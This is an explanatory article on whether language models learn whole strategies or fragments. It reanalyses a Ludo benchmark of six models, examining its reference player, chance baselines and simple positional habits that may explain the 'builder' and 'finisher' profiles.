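# Do language models learn complete strategic skill or only parts of it?

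## What strategic skill consists of and how language models learn it

Strategic skill is the ability to choose good actions when the outcome depends on later events and other players. Chess and bargaining over a price both require it. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show it to some degree, although much of their training is predicting text. Researchers often measure it with games, because a game has fixed rules and a computer can often work out which moves are good.

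A language model may choose well in one kind of situation and badly in another, even within one simple game. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on the board game Ludo and found that some tended to bring new pieces into play without finishing them, while others finished pieces but neglected to bring out new ones. The paper concluded that language models learn "partial strategies, not complete ones". Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a complete strategy would be and how a program that learns from text could learn only part of one.

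### Strategy and the standard of good play

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to illustrate the main ideas. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. A good player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent from completing one, and otherwise looks for a fork, a move that creates two threats at once so the opponent cannot block both. If neither player makes a mistake, the game ends in a draw.

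The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a player's pure strategy as one that specifies a choice for each time the player has to choose. A bad strategy can be complete in this sense. In tic-tac-toe, "always take the free square nearest the top left" covers every position but loses to an attentive opponent. The important question for language models is whether their choices are good throughout the game.

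The standard for a good move usually comes from a program, called the reference player. For tic-tac-toe the natural choice is minimax, which follows every possible continuation to the end, assuming that each side always picks its best move. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) count a model's move as right if minimax could have chosen it. They leave out positions in which every legal move is equally good, such as the empty board, where all nine opening squares lead to a draw under perfect play. A model's agreement rate is the share of positions in which it picks the reference player's move. Testers can collect these positions from whole games or prepare them one by one. A prepared position that calls for one decision is called a spot.

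An agreement rate means little without the chance level, which is the expected score of a player who picks legal moves at random. If a spot has *n* legal moves and *m* of them are right, a random pick is right with probability *m/n*, and the chance level of a test is the average of these fractions over its spots. For example, if a test has three spots, with one right move out of five, two out of four, and one out of two, the chance level is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 40%. A model that scores 40% on this test does no better than random choice.

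Agreement rates also don't show how the player arrived at the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, divide strategic reasoning in chess into nine stages, which include keeping track of the board, looking ahead, forming a longer plan, weighing trade-offs and choosing a move. Of the 84 groups of studies in their survey, 63 dealt with the choice of a move and only 17 with planning. They warn against taking a good move as proof of a plan, or weak play as proof that every ability is missing.

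The model LIMO's answer to one position in *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on tic-tac-toe and three invented games related to it, supports the first warning. LIMO found the only square that makes a fork and forces a win, but its written reasoning wrongly concluded that a careful opponent would reach a draw.

Strategic skill can be divided into stages of reasoning or into kinds of situation. Most of the evidence on language models concerns kinds of situation, because a model's moves are easier to observe than its reasoning. In this second sense, a model has partial skill if it chooses well in some kinds of situation and systematically poorly in others.

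### Three meanings of "complete"

In the simplest sense, complete strategic skill means coverage, or competence in every part of the skill. A tic-tac-toe player with full coverage can finish a line, block an opponent's line and build a fork.

Complete skill requires weighing aims against each other as well as coverage, and weighing is harder. Two aims often compete for the same move. A player may handle "complete your line" and "block theirs" perfectly when only one applies and still go wrong when both do, because the rules do not include their order of priority. In the position where LIMO found the fork, most of the models that Mishra and colleagues examined took the centre square instead, a sensible defensive move that gave up a forced win.

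"Complete" can also mean consistent, in that a player makes the same choices when only the game's presentation changes. This is separate from playing well, since a player can make the same bad choices in every version. Rada and Lisý tested consistency by disguising tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. Another version added five to every number. In that version, GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell from 88% correct moves on the ordinary board to about 79%, while GPT-5 mini rose from 92% to 97%. Most models changed little, which counts against the idea that they only recite moves for a familiar grid.

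### Partial skill, low skill and style

Suppose a game has two kinds of position, A and B. Two players, Ada and Ben, take a test with 20 positions of each kind. Each position has two legal moves, and only one is correct.

| Player | Right in A | Right in B | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Ben | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

The players look the same in the last column. The two columns before it give each player's behavioural profile, which is a set of rates, one for each kind of situation, and these profiles differ almost completely. Ada has low skill, doing no better than a coin flip in any kind of situation. Ben, by contrast, fails systematically in B. He got all 20 positions there wrong, which someone flipping a coin would do about once in a million attempts.

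A player's overall rate also depends on the mix of positions. If a share *w* of the test comes from A and the rest from B, the overall rate is *w* times the rate in A plus (1 − *w*) times the rate in B. With 80% of the positions from A, Ben scores 80% and Ada still scores 50%, so the choice of test positions determines who ranks higher. In a real game, an opponent may have the same influence by steering play towards B.

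Even the profile can mislead in two ways. First, Ben may score perfectly in A without understanding it. He would get the same scores by following one fixed habit, such as always moving the piece that is furthest ahead, if that habit were right in every A position and wrong in every B position. A tester can check for this by using A positions in which the habit gives the wrong answer. Second, Ada's flat 50% may come from categories that are too coarse. She could be right in every A position near the edge of the board and wrong in every other A position.

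Style is a preference between equally good moves. One tic-tac-toe player opens in the corner and another in the centre, and both draw against perfect defence. A tester who accepts only the reference player's move will mark one of them wrong. Whether a choice is style or error also depends on the opponent, because two openings that both draw against perfect play may differ in how many chances they give a beginner to go wrong.

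Real models can also differ as Ada and Ben do, with each stronger at a different skill. In Mishra and colleagues' tests on ordinary tic-tac-toe, LIMO scored 79% overall and EXAONE-Deep-2.4B, a much smaller model, scored 77%. LIMO found 94% of the winning moves, 75% of the blocks and 61% of the forks, while EXAONE found 78%, 98% and 53%. Both models are old by now, and Rada and Lisý found that newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play this game almost perfectly, so the particular gaps matter less than the fact that the overall scores were nearly equal despite them.

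### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers with no abilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it receives a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word fragment. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the model's errors. Some representation of the game helps the model predict the next move in a game record, so strategic ability can arise without anyone intending it.

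Developers then usually fine-tune the model to imitate examples of the answers they want, each paired with a prompt. Sometimes another model writes these examples. Microsoft AI (2026) decided against such imitation for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and relied on pretraining followed by many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

Unlike imitation, reward training has the model produce its own attempts. A program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In a game, the score can simply be whether the model wins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, but it still describes the resulting abilities as "jagged", meaning that models succeed at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones.

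Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This lets a model list moves and follow a line of play, using each written step as input to the next, without any change to its weights. Findings about models that answer immediately may therefore not apply to these models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used models without extensions such as written reasoning, and that work on reasoning models complicates their findings.

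A language model can learn a great deal about the strategy of a popular game from text. For chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi point to opening theory, annotated games, tactical puzzles, instruction and online discussion. But most of this material records what somebody did or recommends what to do, and it seldom gives the value of the moves not played. For example, in a tic-tac-toe game that fills the board, the players choose from nine free squares, then eight, and so on down to one, for a total of 45 options. The written record contains the nine they chose and the result, but nothing about the other 36. Written advice has a related gap, since a maxim such as "develop early" gives an aim but rarely specifies how much of another aim to give up for it.

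Training data can include those missing values if someone computes them. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a model on chess positions annotated by a chess engine. The model reached grandmaster-level play without explicitly searching through future moves.

Reward training is another way to fill the gap, because the model can try the neglected moves itself. But the win or loss comes at the end of the game, and Rada and Lisý call that signal too coarse to separate strong moves from mistakes. Over very many games, mistakes should lead to worse average results, provided the model still tries the alternatives often enough.

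### Three competing answers

One explanation for partial skill is that models learn separate fragments of strategy in pretraining, and these fragments need not fit together. Jain and Kumar interpret their Ludo results this way, though they tested the models' moves and did not examine the training data. The explanation fits the way strategic advice appears in text. It predicts that training on one part of a skill will leave the other parts largely unchanged, and that errors will be concentrated where two aims compete. The explanation is weaker in cases like Ben's, where a single crude habit can look like half a strategy.

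Others can reply that a model has one general ability that is still incomplete. Such an ability would succeed in easier situations and fail in harder ones. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with results from all 144 basic games in which two players have two options each. The models made the theoretically recommended choice less often in more complex games, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.42, close to the −0.44 for people on the same games. The correlation was much weaker (−0.18) for a reasoning model that already scored near the top of the scale. Rada and Lisý's results for newer models also fit this view. Three of those models played tic-tac-toe almost without error, but each lost all ten of its games of Connect Four, a larger game of lining up four discs, against an imperfect search program.

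The view that blocking is simply harder than winning does not easily explain crossing profiles. EXAONE is better at blocks while LIMO is better at wins, and no single scale of difficulty yields both results. The same problem appears across games, since *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports nearly equal overall ratings but opposite strengths for two leading models. A defender of the view can allow for a general level of skill with deviations around it. *GENSTRAT* (2026) looks for such deviations by relating each model's strength in 50 games to five properties of the games.

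The remaining possibility is that models have the skill but do not always use it. Nim, in which players remove objects from piles, has a known winning formula. Two model families, Qwen and Ministral, had learned this formula, but the language of play affected whether they produced it. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that they mentioned it much less often when they played in Arabic or Hebrew, and also won much less often. Most of the remaining mentions came from the few games in which the model switched to Latin script partway through its reasoning.

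Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, found something similar in one-shot games. Most models could work out the best reply when told how deeply an opponent would reason, but in more complex settings they sometimes used rules of thumb instead. The models may have had the skill to reason in those settings without using it, or the settings may have exceeded the limits of a general ability.

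Experiments can distinguish between these accounts. If a new prompt, another language or more time to reason restores good play, without further training or a hint of the answer in the prompt, the model already had the skill. If not, an experimenter can train the model on one part of the skill and measure the part left out. Improvement in the untrained part would suggest a general ability, while no improvement would suggest separate fragments. The answer may also differ between models, and a model may leave pretraining with fragments that reward training later joins together.

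## How the Ludo test works and what it counts as good play

Ludo is a race game for two to four players. Each player has four pieces, which start in an area called the base, travel once around a shared track and then turn into a private lane called the home path. The first player to get all four pieces to the end of that lane wins. On each turn, a die roll sets the distance and the player chooses which piece to move, so the player has at most four options.

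People play Ludo by many different rules, and the details affect which moves are good. In the version that Jain and Kumar programmed, the track has 52 squares, numbered 0 to 51, and each home path has six. These are the other rules that matter:

- A piece leaves the base only on a six, and it lands on its owner's start square.
- A six also earns another roll.
- A piece that lands on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the base. Captures cannot happen on the eight safe squares, which include the four start squares, or in the home path, which opponents cannot enter.
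- A piece needs the exact number to finish. If it is three squares short, only a three will finish it, and a higher roll cannot move it at all.
- Two pieces of the same player cannot share a square, except at the finish.

A capture can set a player back many rolls. Moving a piece 49 squares takes about 14 average rolls. If an opponent then captures it, the owner loses all of that progress and must roll another six, which takes six rolls on average, to bring the piece back.

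*Skill Dominance Analysis of Two(Four)-player, Three(Five)-dice Variant of the Ludo Game* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2024) describes the common rules, under which a player also rolls again after capturing a piece or bringing one home. Jain and Kumar's version gives no extra roll for either. Their prompt mentions the extra roll for a six but doesn't rule out the other two, so a model that had learned the common rules from text might overvalue capturing pieces and bringing them home.

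### One decision per board

Jain and Kumar built 480 boards by hand, 40 in each of 12 categories, and asked models for one move on each. They call the test LudoBench. An unrelated benchmark in *LLMs as Rules Oracles* has the same name, but it tests whether models can understand tabletop games from pictures and rulebooks.

In five of the categories, the player chooses between two aims. Four of these offer a choice between capturing a piece and one alternative: finishing a piece, moving along the home path, reaching a safe square, or bringing out a new piece. In the fifth, the player can reach a safe square or bring out a piece. Another four categories measure simpler preferences. Three test whether a player captures, seeks safety, or moves along the home path when there is no major competing aim, and the fourth tests whether it uses a six to bring out a piece or to advance one. Two more categories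 test the rules, with pieces that cannot move because another piece blocks them or because they would overshoot the finish.

The last category tests whether an account of earlier play changes the model's decision. Each board appears twice, once with a neutral history and once with a note that an opponent captured one of the model's pieces earlier. In the paper's printed example, the model has pieces on squares 18 and 11 and has rolled a five, and the opponent has pieces on 23 and 16, so both legal moves capture a piece. On this board, the history can affect which piece the model captures, but not whether it captures one.

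The prompt describes the rules and gives the position of every piece as a number. It doesn't list the legal moves, so the model has to work out where each piece would land and whether it may go there. The model must answer with a piece number followed by a one-line reason. It therefore has to choose a move before writing any explanation, without the written reasoning that many current models rely on. Jain and Kumar set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0, so each model gives its most likely answer. They also ran every board with four added instructions, such as to play aggressively or safely, but the main results come from the plain prompt.

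The behavioural rates, such as how often a model captures, cover legal answers only. This separates ignorance of the rules from strategic preference, but it means that a model with many illegal answers is measured on fewer boards, and perhaps easier ones. The agreement rate, by contrast, seems to count an illegal answer as a disagreement, since Jain and Kumar attribute one model's low agreement in the overshoot category to its illegal moves.

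In one of the published test positions, from the category that sets capture against safety, the model has rolled a six in a two-player game. Its pieces stand on squares 43 and 41, with two more in the base. The opponent has one piece on square 49, eight squares short of the finish, and three in the base. The model can capture that piece by moving from 43 to 49, or reach a safe square by moving from 41 to 47. Because it rolled a six, it can also bring out a piece, an option not included in the category's name.

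Capturing is clearly the best move here. It sets the opponent back 49 squares and leaves all four of its pieces in the base. Moving to the safe square gains almost nothing, because neither of the model's pieces is in danger. The opponent's only active piece is already ahead of them and about to leave the track, and any piece coming out of the base would need most of a lap to reach them.

### The reference player

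For most boards the best move is less obvious, so Jain and Kumar use a search program as the reference player. The program uses expectiminimax, which extends minimax to games with dice. Because no player chooses the die roll, expectiminimax averages over the six possible rolls.

In a two-player game, the program tries each legal move. For each one, it finds the opponent's best reply to each of the six possible rolls and scores the position after that reply. The move's value is the average of the six scores, and the program picks the move with the highest value. Jain and Kumar set the search depth to 2, which by their equations means one move and one reply. After a six, however, the same player rolls again, so the second step is another move by that player and the search stops before it reaches the opponent's reply.

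A search this short almost never reaches the end of the game, so the program needs a way to score unfinished positions. It uses this formula:

V = 0.0025 × progress + 0.20 × finished − 0.05 × in base + 0.01 × safe

Each term is a difference between the two players. "Progress" is the number of squares the reference player's pieces have travelled minus the number the opponent's have, and "finished" is the difference in finished pieces. The last two terms compare how many pieces each player has in the base and how many each has on safe squares. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

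Suppose the reference player has a piece 30 squares from its start, on an ordinary square, and an opponent's piece is four squares behind it. If the opponent rolls a four and captures the piece, the player loses 30 squares of progress and has one more piece in the base, a loss of 0.0025 × 30 + 0.05 = 0.125. The chance of that roll is one in six, so the threat lowers the average by 0.125 / 6, or about 0.02. The search would give up about eight squares of progress to avoid this threat, since 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

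### What the weights imply

Jain and Kumar chose the four weights themselves, and simple arithmetic shows how much these weights determine in advance what counts as good play. The table gives the immediate gain from each kind of move in a two-player game, before any lookahead. The values are for a piece that does not start from a safe square; starting from one would lower the gain by 0.01.

| Move | Gain in V |
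|---|---|
| Finish a piece | 0.2025 to 0.215 |
| Capture a piece | 0.055 to about 0.19 |
| Bring out a piece | about 0.06 |
| Advance six squares to a safe square | 0.025 |
| Advance six squares to an ordinary square | 0.015 |

Finishing a piece adds 0.20 plus a little for progress. A capture adds 0.05 for putting another of the opponent's pieces in the base, plus 0.0025 for each square that the opponent loses or the capturing piece moves. Bringing out a piece adds 0.05 for leaving the base and 0.01 because the start square is safe. In the published spot, capturing is worth 0.1875, bringing out a piece 0.06 and moving to the safe square 0.025, so the formula favors capturing, which is the obvious move.

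By the paper's main standard, a strong player always brings out new pieces and always finishes them. Both parts of this standard follow largely from these weights.

When a roll allows either a finish or a capture, the formula always favours finishing. The moving piece advances the same distance in both cases, so its progress cancels out. If the opponent's piece has travelled *L* squares, finishing scores 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0025 × *L* more than capturing. This difference would reach zero at *L* = 60, but a piece that can still be captured has travelled at most 51 squares. If the finishing weight were 0.15 instead of 0.20, capturing would score higher once the opponent's piece had travelled more than 40 squares, as it has in the published spot.

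A weight of 0.20 is hard to justify from the rules alone, because it equals 80 squares of progress and the whole journey from the start square to the finish is only 57. Jain and Kumar argue that finishing is a permanent step towards winning, whereas a capture only delays the opponent. But a piece in the home path is already safe from capture, so the player can often finish it later, while the chance to capture may be gone by the next turn. Waiting also has drawbacks, since the piece needs an exact roll to finish and the player may roll numbers that no piece can use. A deeper search could weigh these risks. A search of one move and one reply normally stops before the player's next roll, so it gives no credit for a postponed finish.

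The case for bringing out pieces is stronger. Any roll can advance a piece on the track, but only a six can release one from the base, so using a six to advance a piece usually wastes it. Bringing out a piece still ranks higher when the extra roll is taken into account. Suppose a player has one piece on the track and can't reach a capture, a finish or another safe square. Bringing out a piece and then making the best use of the next roll gains about 0.069 on average, while advancing first gains about 0.031, even though a second six would still let the player bring out a piece.

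These figures apply to two-player games, which make up only 14 of the 40 boards in each category. On the other boards, the program scores each player separately and subtracts the average of all the scores from each one, so harm to one opponent counts for less. If the same weights apply, finishing a piece in a four-player game counts for three quarters as much as in a two-player game, but the damage from a capture counts for only a quarter as much, so the preference for finishing is even stronger.

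The number of players can change which move counts as better. When a player rolls a six in a two-player game, capturing always scores higher than bringing out a piece, counting only the immediate effect of the move. In a four-player game, capturing scores higher only if the captured piece has travelled more than 34 squares. This probably helps explain why the reference player captures in just 68% of the positions where the alternative is to bring out a piece. A model that always captured in those positions would be right or wrong depending partly on the number of players.

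### How strong the standard is

Jain and Kumar compare the reference player with two simpler programs. One picks a legal move at random. The other, a one-step rule, scores each move and plays the highest-scoring one. An ordinary move scores the piece's new distance from its start. Leaving the base scores 50, and moves in the home path score slightly more. A capture adds 100 and a safe square adds 20. The scores don't depend on what the opponent might do next.

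The table shows how the three programs behave in the eight categories for which the paper reports their preferences.

| Available choice | Move counted | Random | One-step rule | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, no major rival aim | Capture | 45% | 100% | 88% |
| Safe square, no major rival aim | Safe square | 53% | 75% | 88% |
| Home path, no capture available | Home path | 50% | 100% | 13% |
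| Bring out or advance on a six | Bring out | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Capture or finish | Finish | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Capture or home path | Capture | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| Capture or safe square | Capture | 63% | 100% | 98% |
| Capture or bring out | Capture | 23% | 100% | 68% |

The chance level for bringing out a piece is as high as 78%, probably because every piece waiting in the base counts as a separate legal move. For example, with one piece on the track and three in the base, three of the four legal moves bring out a piece.

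Jain and Kumar's one-step rule brings out a piece every time and never finishes one when it could capture instead. They call models that lean this way builders and those that lean the other way finishers, so the rule is a perfect builder. It fails to finish only because a capture scores 100 points, and a language model with the same profile may also be following one strong habit.

This perfect builder is not a weak player either. Although it follows a one-step rule, it lost to the reference player in only 59% of 200 games. Allowing for sampling error, the reference player's true win rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 66%, so it is probably the better player, but the margin could be small. That margin also reflects every difference between the two programs, so the games do not show that finishing instead of capturing caused it.

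Dice also narrow the gap between good and mediocre players, so 59% is a stronger result in Ludo than it would be in chess. In *Designing Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Heuristic AI Agents*, Yadav (2024) ran 500 games between each pair of programs in two-player Ludo without safe squares. A rule-based player beat a random one in about 87% of games. The best program used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from a position and concentrates on the moves that do well. It beat the rule-based player in 58% of games and a minimax player in 60%, while the minimax player tied with the rule-based one. In *TD(λ) and Q-learning based Ludo players*, Alhajry, Alvi and Ahmed (2012) used reinforcement learning to train programs that only slightly outperformed a hand-written expert player.

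A margin of 59% is therefore respectable for Ludo, but it does not make the reference player the "strategic ceiling" that Jain and Kumar call it. Yadav's results suggest that a stronger reference player could be built. They cannot show that tree search would beat this one, because they come from different rules and programs.

The clearest reason for doubt comes from the home path. In positions where a piece can move along it and no capture is available, the one-step rule always makes that move, while the reference player does so in only 13%. A piece in the home path is out of danger, but it can no longer capture, and the exact-roll rule limits which numbers it can use. The formula accounts for none of this. It gives a move into the home path the same credit as any other advance of that length, while a move to a safe square gets an extra 0.01, and the search usually ends before reaching the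 large reward for finishing. A model that takes its pieces home in these positions therefore agrees less often with the reference player, but the study doesn't establish that those moves are bad.

Banerjee and Mukherjee's work on other versions of Ludo also suggests that bringing pieces home early is not always good strategy. In their two-player version, players choose among three dice, every piece starts in play, and the higher score after a fixed number of turns wins. Although each finished piece earns a 56-point bonus, in a rough calculation for a 16-turn game, a player who pushed the leading pieces home scored 73 points, while one who brought up the rear pieces scored 90.5. In their simulations, the best strategy also changed with the length of the game. The result concerns a plan for many turns, so it is weak evidence about whether to take a finish that is one roll away, but it shows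 that what counts as balanced play depends on the rules and scoring.

Jain and Kumar describe their reference player as "depth-limited (not globally optimal)", with a hand-tuned formula for scoring positions. They also note that the test covers single decisions, that the models played no full games, and that the rates come without confidence intervals. However, they count every disagreement with the reference player as a suboptimal move, even though, by their own description, the reference player's choice may not be the best one. The agreement rate also counts a move that is nearly as good as the reference player's the same as a blunder, although the search computes a value for every move that could be used to distinguish them. Games that a computer can solve exactly allow a stricter standard, because equilibrium play does not depend on anyone's choice of scoring weights.

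## Builders and finishers among six models

Jain and Kumar tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and the small Qwen-2.5-7B. Each agreed with the reference player on 40–46% of the boards. The models differed far more within single categories, where agreement ranged from 0% to 100%. The clearest differences were in whether they used a six to bring out a new piece and whether they finished a piece when they could capture one instead.

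| Player | Overall agreement | Brings out a piece on a six | Finishes when it could capture | Illegal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45% | 5% | 88% | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 43% | 30% | 80% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 60% | 100% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 82% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46% | 88% | 0% | under 1% |
| Random player | not reported | 78% | 53% | none |
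| Reference player | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

Jain and Kumar classify DeepSeek-Chat and Gemma as builders, and Haiku and the two Qwen models as finishers. They describe Scout as capture-oriented and place it between the two groups. They conclude that each model has learned half of a good strategy. Knowledge of the rules doesn't explain the split, because DeepSeek-Chat and Haiku have opposite profiles even though both almost never made an illegal move.

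### Which rates differ from chance

DeepSeek-Chat brings out a piece 88% of the time, but the random player does so 78% of the time. If a player has probability *p* of bringing out a piece on each of *n* boards, its measured rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 40), or about 6.6 percentage points. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. DeepSeek-Chat is 1.5 standard errors above the random player, Gemma is less than one above, and Scout is about one below, so none of the three clearly brings out pieces more often than chance.

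The random player's long-run average could be several points above or below 78%. All its published rates are multiples of one fortieth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that it made only one random pick on each of the 40 boards.

The finishers' low rates are too far below the random player's 78% to be luck. Haiku is 11 standard errors below it, Qwen-Plus seven and Qwen-2.5-7B nearly three. For finishing, the random player's rate is 53%, with a standard error of about eight points. Haiku and Qwen-Plus are about four standard errors above that, while DeepSeek-Chat, Gemma and Scout are about six below. The test therefore shows that some models finish pieces more often than chance, but not that any model has learned to bring them out.

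Qwen-2.5-7B's perfect finishing score is based on only 16 legal answers, because the model gave illegal answers on 60% of those boards. A player with a 53% chance of finishing would do so 16 times in a row about once in 30,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the 16 boards may not be typical, since they are only the ones on which the model named a piece that could move.

Qwen-2.5-7B may not have been tracking the legal moves at all. It made no illegal moves in the three categories where every roll is a six, but on a six almost any piece can move, including those in the base, so almost any answer is legal. Jain and Kumar instead take this result as a sign that simpler decisions are easier for weaker models. With two pieces in play and a lower roll, a random choice of piece would be illegal half the time. The model's illegal-move rate was between 50% and 68% in seven of the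 other eight categories for which the paper reports illegal moves.

Overall agreement also needs to be compared with chance. Jain and Kumar don't give a chance level, but their published rates allow a rough estimate. On boards where a player can either capture or bring out a new piece, the reference player captures 68% of the time and the random player 23%. If their choices are independent, both capture on 0.68 × 0.23 = 16% of boards and both bring out a piece on 0.32 × 0.77 = 25%, so they agree on about 40%. The same calculation for all eight categories with published preferences gives an average of 52%. That average treats the pieces in the base as interchangeable. If agreement also required choosing the same one of three base pieces, the average would fall to about 44%.

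A player choosing at random among the legal moves would therefore agree with the reference player about 44–52% of the time, compared with 40–46% for the models. This estimate leaves out four categories and assumes that most boards offer two distinct choices, so it cannot show that the models did worse than random play, but the totals give no evidence that they did better. Illegal answers do not explain the low agreement, at least for DeepSeek-Chat and Haiku. The ranking of the models also means little, because each total has a standard error of more than two points.

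Random-level play is plausible for models of this size. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested small models on a newly invented strategy game whose rules and positions they could not have seen in training. When Qwen 2.5 7B had to choose from a list of legal moves, it won 15 games against a random player, lost 20 and drew 15. Llama 3.1 8B won 2 and lost 30. A program with a short list of priorities beat both models in every game.

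### Captures in different situations

If builders value captures and finishers value progress, those preferences should appear in other categories too. The next table shows how often each player took an available capture, broken down by the alternative.

| Player | Finish a piece | Move along the home path | Reach a safe square | Bring out a piece | No major rival aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 100% | 72% | 10% | 23% | 15% |
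| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83% | 34% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 78% | 29% | 27% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12% | 20% | 66% | 93% | 53% |
| Qwen-Plus | 20% | 57% | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 15% | 61% | 50% | 55% |
| Random player | 48% | 35% | 63% | 23% | 45% |

DeepSeek-Chat always captured when the alternative was to finish a piece, which is the most valuable alternative in the reference player's formula. It captured only 10% of the time when the alternative was a safe square, and 15% when there was no important alternative. A stable preference for captures would not produce this pattern.

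DeepSeek-Chat's preference for safe squares depended on the other moves available. It chose safety 90% of the time over a capture, but only 12% of the time when there was no major rival aim. In that second situation, the random player reached safety on 53% of the boards. A model with no preference about safety should have scored about the same, so DeepSeek-Chat must have been regularly choosing some other piece. It also scored far below chance at capturing and at moving along the home path when those aims had no major rival.

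Gemma and Scout show the same reversals. Scout's numbers are close to the builders' in every column, and it captured less often than the random player when nothing competed with capturing. Its separate label as a capture-oriented model therefore has little support.

The term "builder" also suggests more than the test measured. Jain and Kumar report finishing rates only for boards where a capture was also possible, so their results do not show whether these models would finish a piece instead of making an ordinary advance. The models might do so routinely in a full game.

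### Two simple rules that fit most of the results

A simpler explanation, which Jain and Kumar do not test, is that some models tend to move whichever piece is furthest ahead and others whichever is furthest back. Neither habit requires any judgement about captures, safety or finishing. In five categories, the rules of Ludo determine which move each habit would produce. For example, a piece that can finish is always ahead of a piece that can capture with the same roll, because captures happen only on the shared track. Given that choice, a player that always moved its front piece would finish, and one that always moved its rear piece would capture.

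| Move counted | Front-piece rule | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rear-piece rule | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring out a piece instead of advancing | 0% | 5% | 100% | 88% |
| Finish instead of capturing | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Move along the home path instead of capturing | 100% | 80% | 0% | 28% |
| Move along the home path, no capture available | 100% | 82% | 0% | 17% |
| Bring out a piece instead of capturing | 0% | 7% | 100% | 78% |

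Across these five categories, the front-piece rule matches an average of 88% of Haiku's legal choices. The rear-piece rule matches 84% for DeepSeek-Chat, 84% for Gemma and 80% for Scout. The random player matches the rear-piece rule 58% of the time and the front-piece rule 43%. Following these rules would almost automatically split the models into builders and finishers, since a front-piece player finishes but never uses a six to bring out a piece if it can advance instead, while a rear-piece player does the reverse.

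The rear-piece rule may also explain DeepSeek-Chat's strange record on captures. In the published board that sets capture against safety, with pieces on squares 43 and 41, the front piece makes the capture. A player following the rear-piece rule would instead use its six to bring out a new piece, which would land on a safe start square. The reported capture and safety rates in this category add up to about 100% for every model, so the scoring may count that move as choosing safety. This explanation depends heavily on whether other boards have the same arrangement, and the paper prints too few of them to tell.

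The models may also be choosing by a piece's position in the list rather than its position on the board. In the published examples, each player's most advanced piece comes first in the list and the pieces in the base come last, so a model that tended to name piece 0 would look like a finisher. A model that tended to name piece 1 would look like a builder whenever only one piece was in play, because piece 1 would be in the base.

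Some small models do have such habits. In Lucca's game, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option in 66% of its decisions against the random player, compared with 27% for uniform random choice. When Lucca shuffled the options, the model still picked the first one 62% of the time. Shuffling made no clear difference to the results against the random player, so the order of the list didn't explain why the model played badly. But shuffling cut Qwen 2.5 7B's actions per turn from 2.7 to 1.1, while its win rate changed by less than the margin of error. A model's style of play may therefore depend on how the options are presented even when its playing strength does not.

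Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a more extreme version in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded every decision in five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. Equilibrium play required different actions in different situations in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model always chose the same action when it had the same legal moves. These tests used a temperature of 0, as in the Ludo study. At a temperature of 0.2, completely fixed behaviour fell from 16 to 5 of the 46 combinations they could assess, which include some where the equilibrium strategy was also constant. Some of the sharp contrasts in the Ludo table might also soften at a higher temperature.

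*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents chose songs from a list of 48. Most of the language models showed little bias towards particular positions in the list, and people showed more. There is no direct evidence that Haiku or DeepSeek-Chat relied on list order in Ludo.

The results for Qwen-Plus are evidence against a pure front-piece rule. When it could either finish a piece or capture, it finished 80% of the time, but it chose the home path over a capture only 42% of the time. A model following the rule would do both equally often. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so Qwen-Plus probably gives some weight to finishing. Haiku's two rates, 88% and 80%, are too close to show the same thing.

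A habit of moving the front piece can also be a crude strategy in Ludo, since it brings pieces home one at a time. The objection to the "half a strategy" interpretation is that a player with this habit may never have learned when finishing is better than capturing. The same habit would lead it to choose correctly in those cases and wrongly when it rolls a six.

### Instructions to play differently

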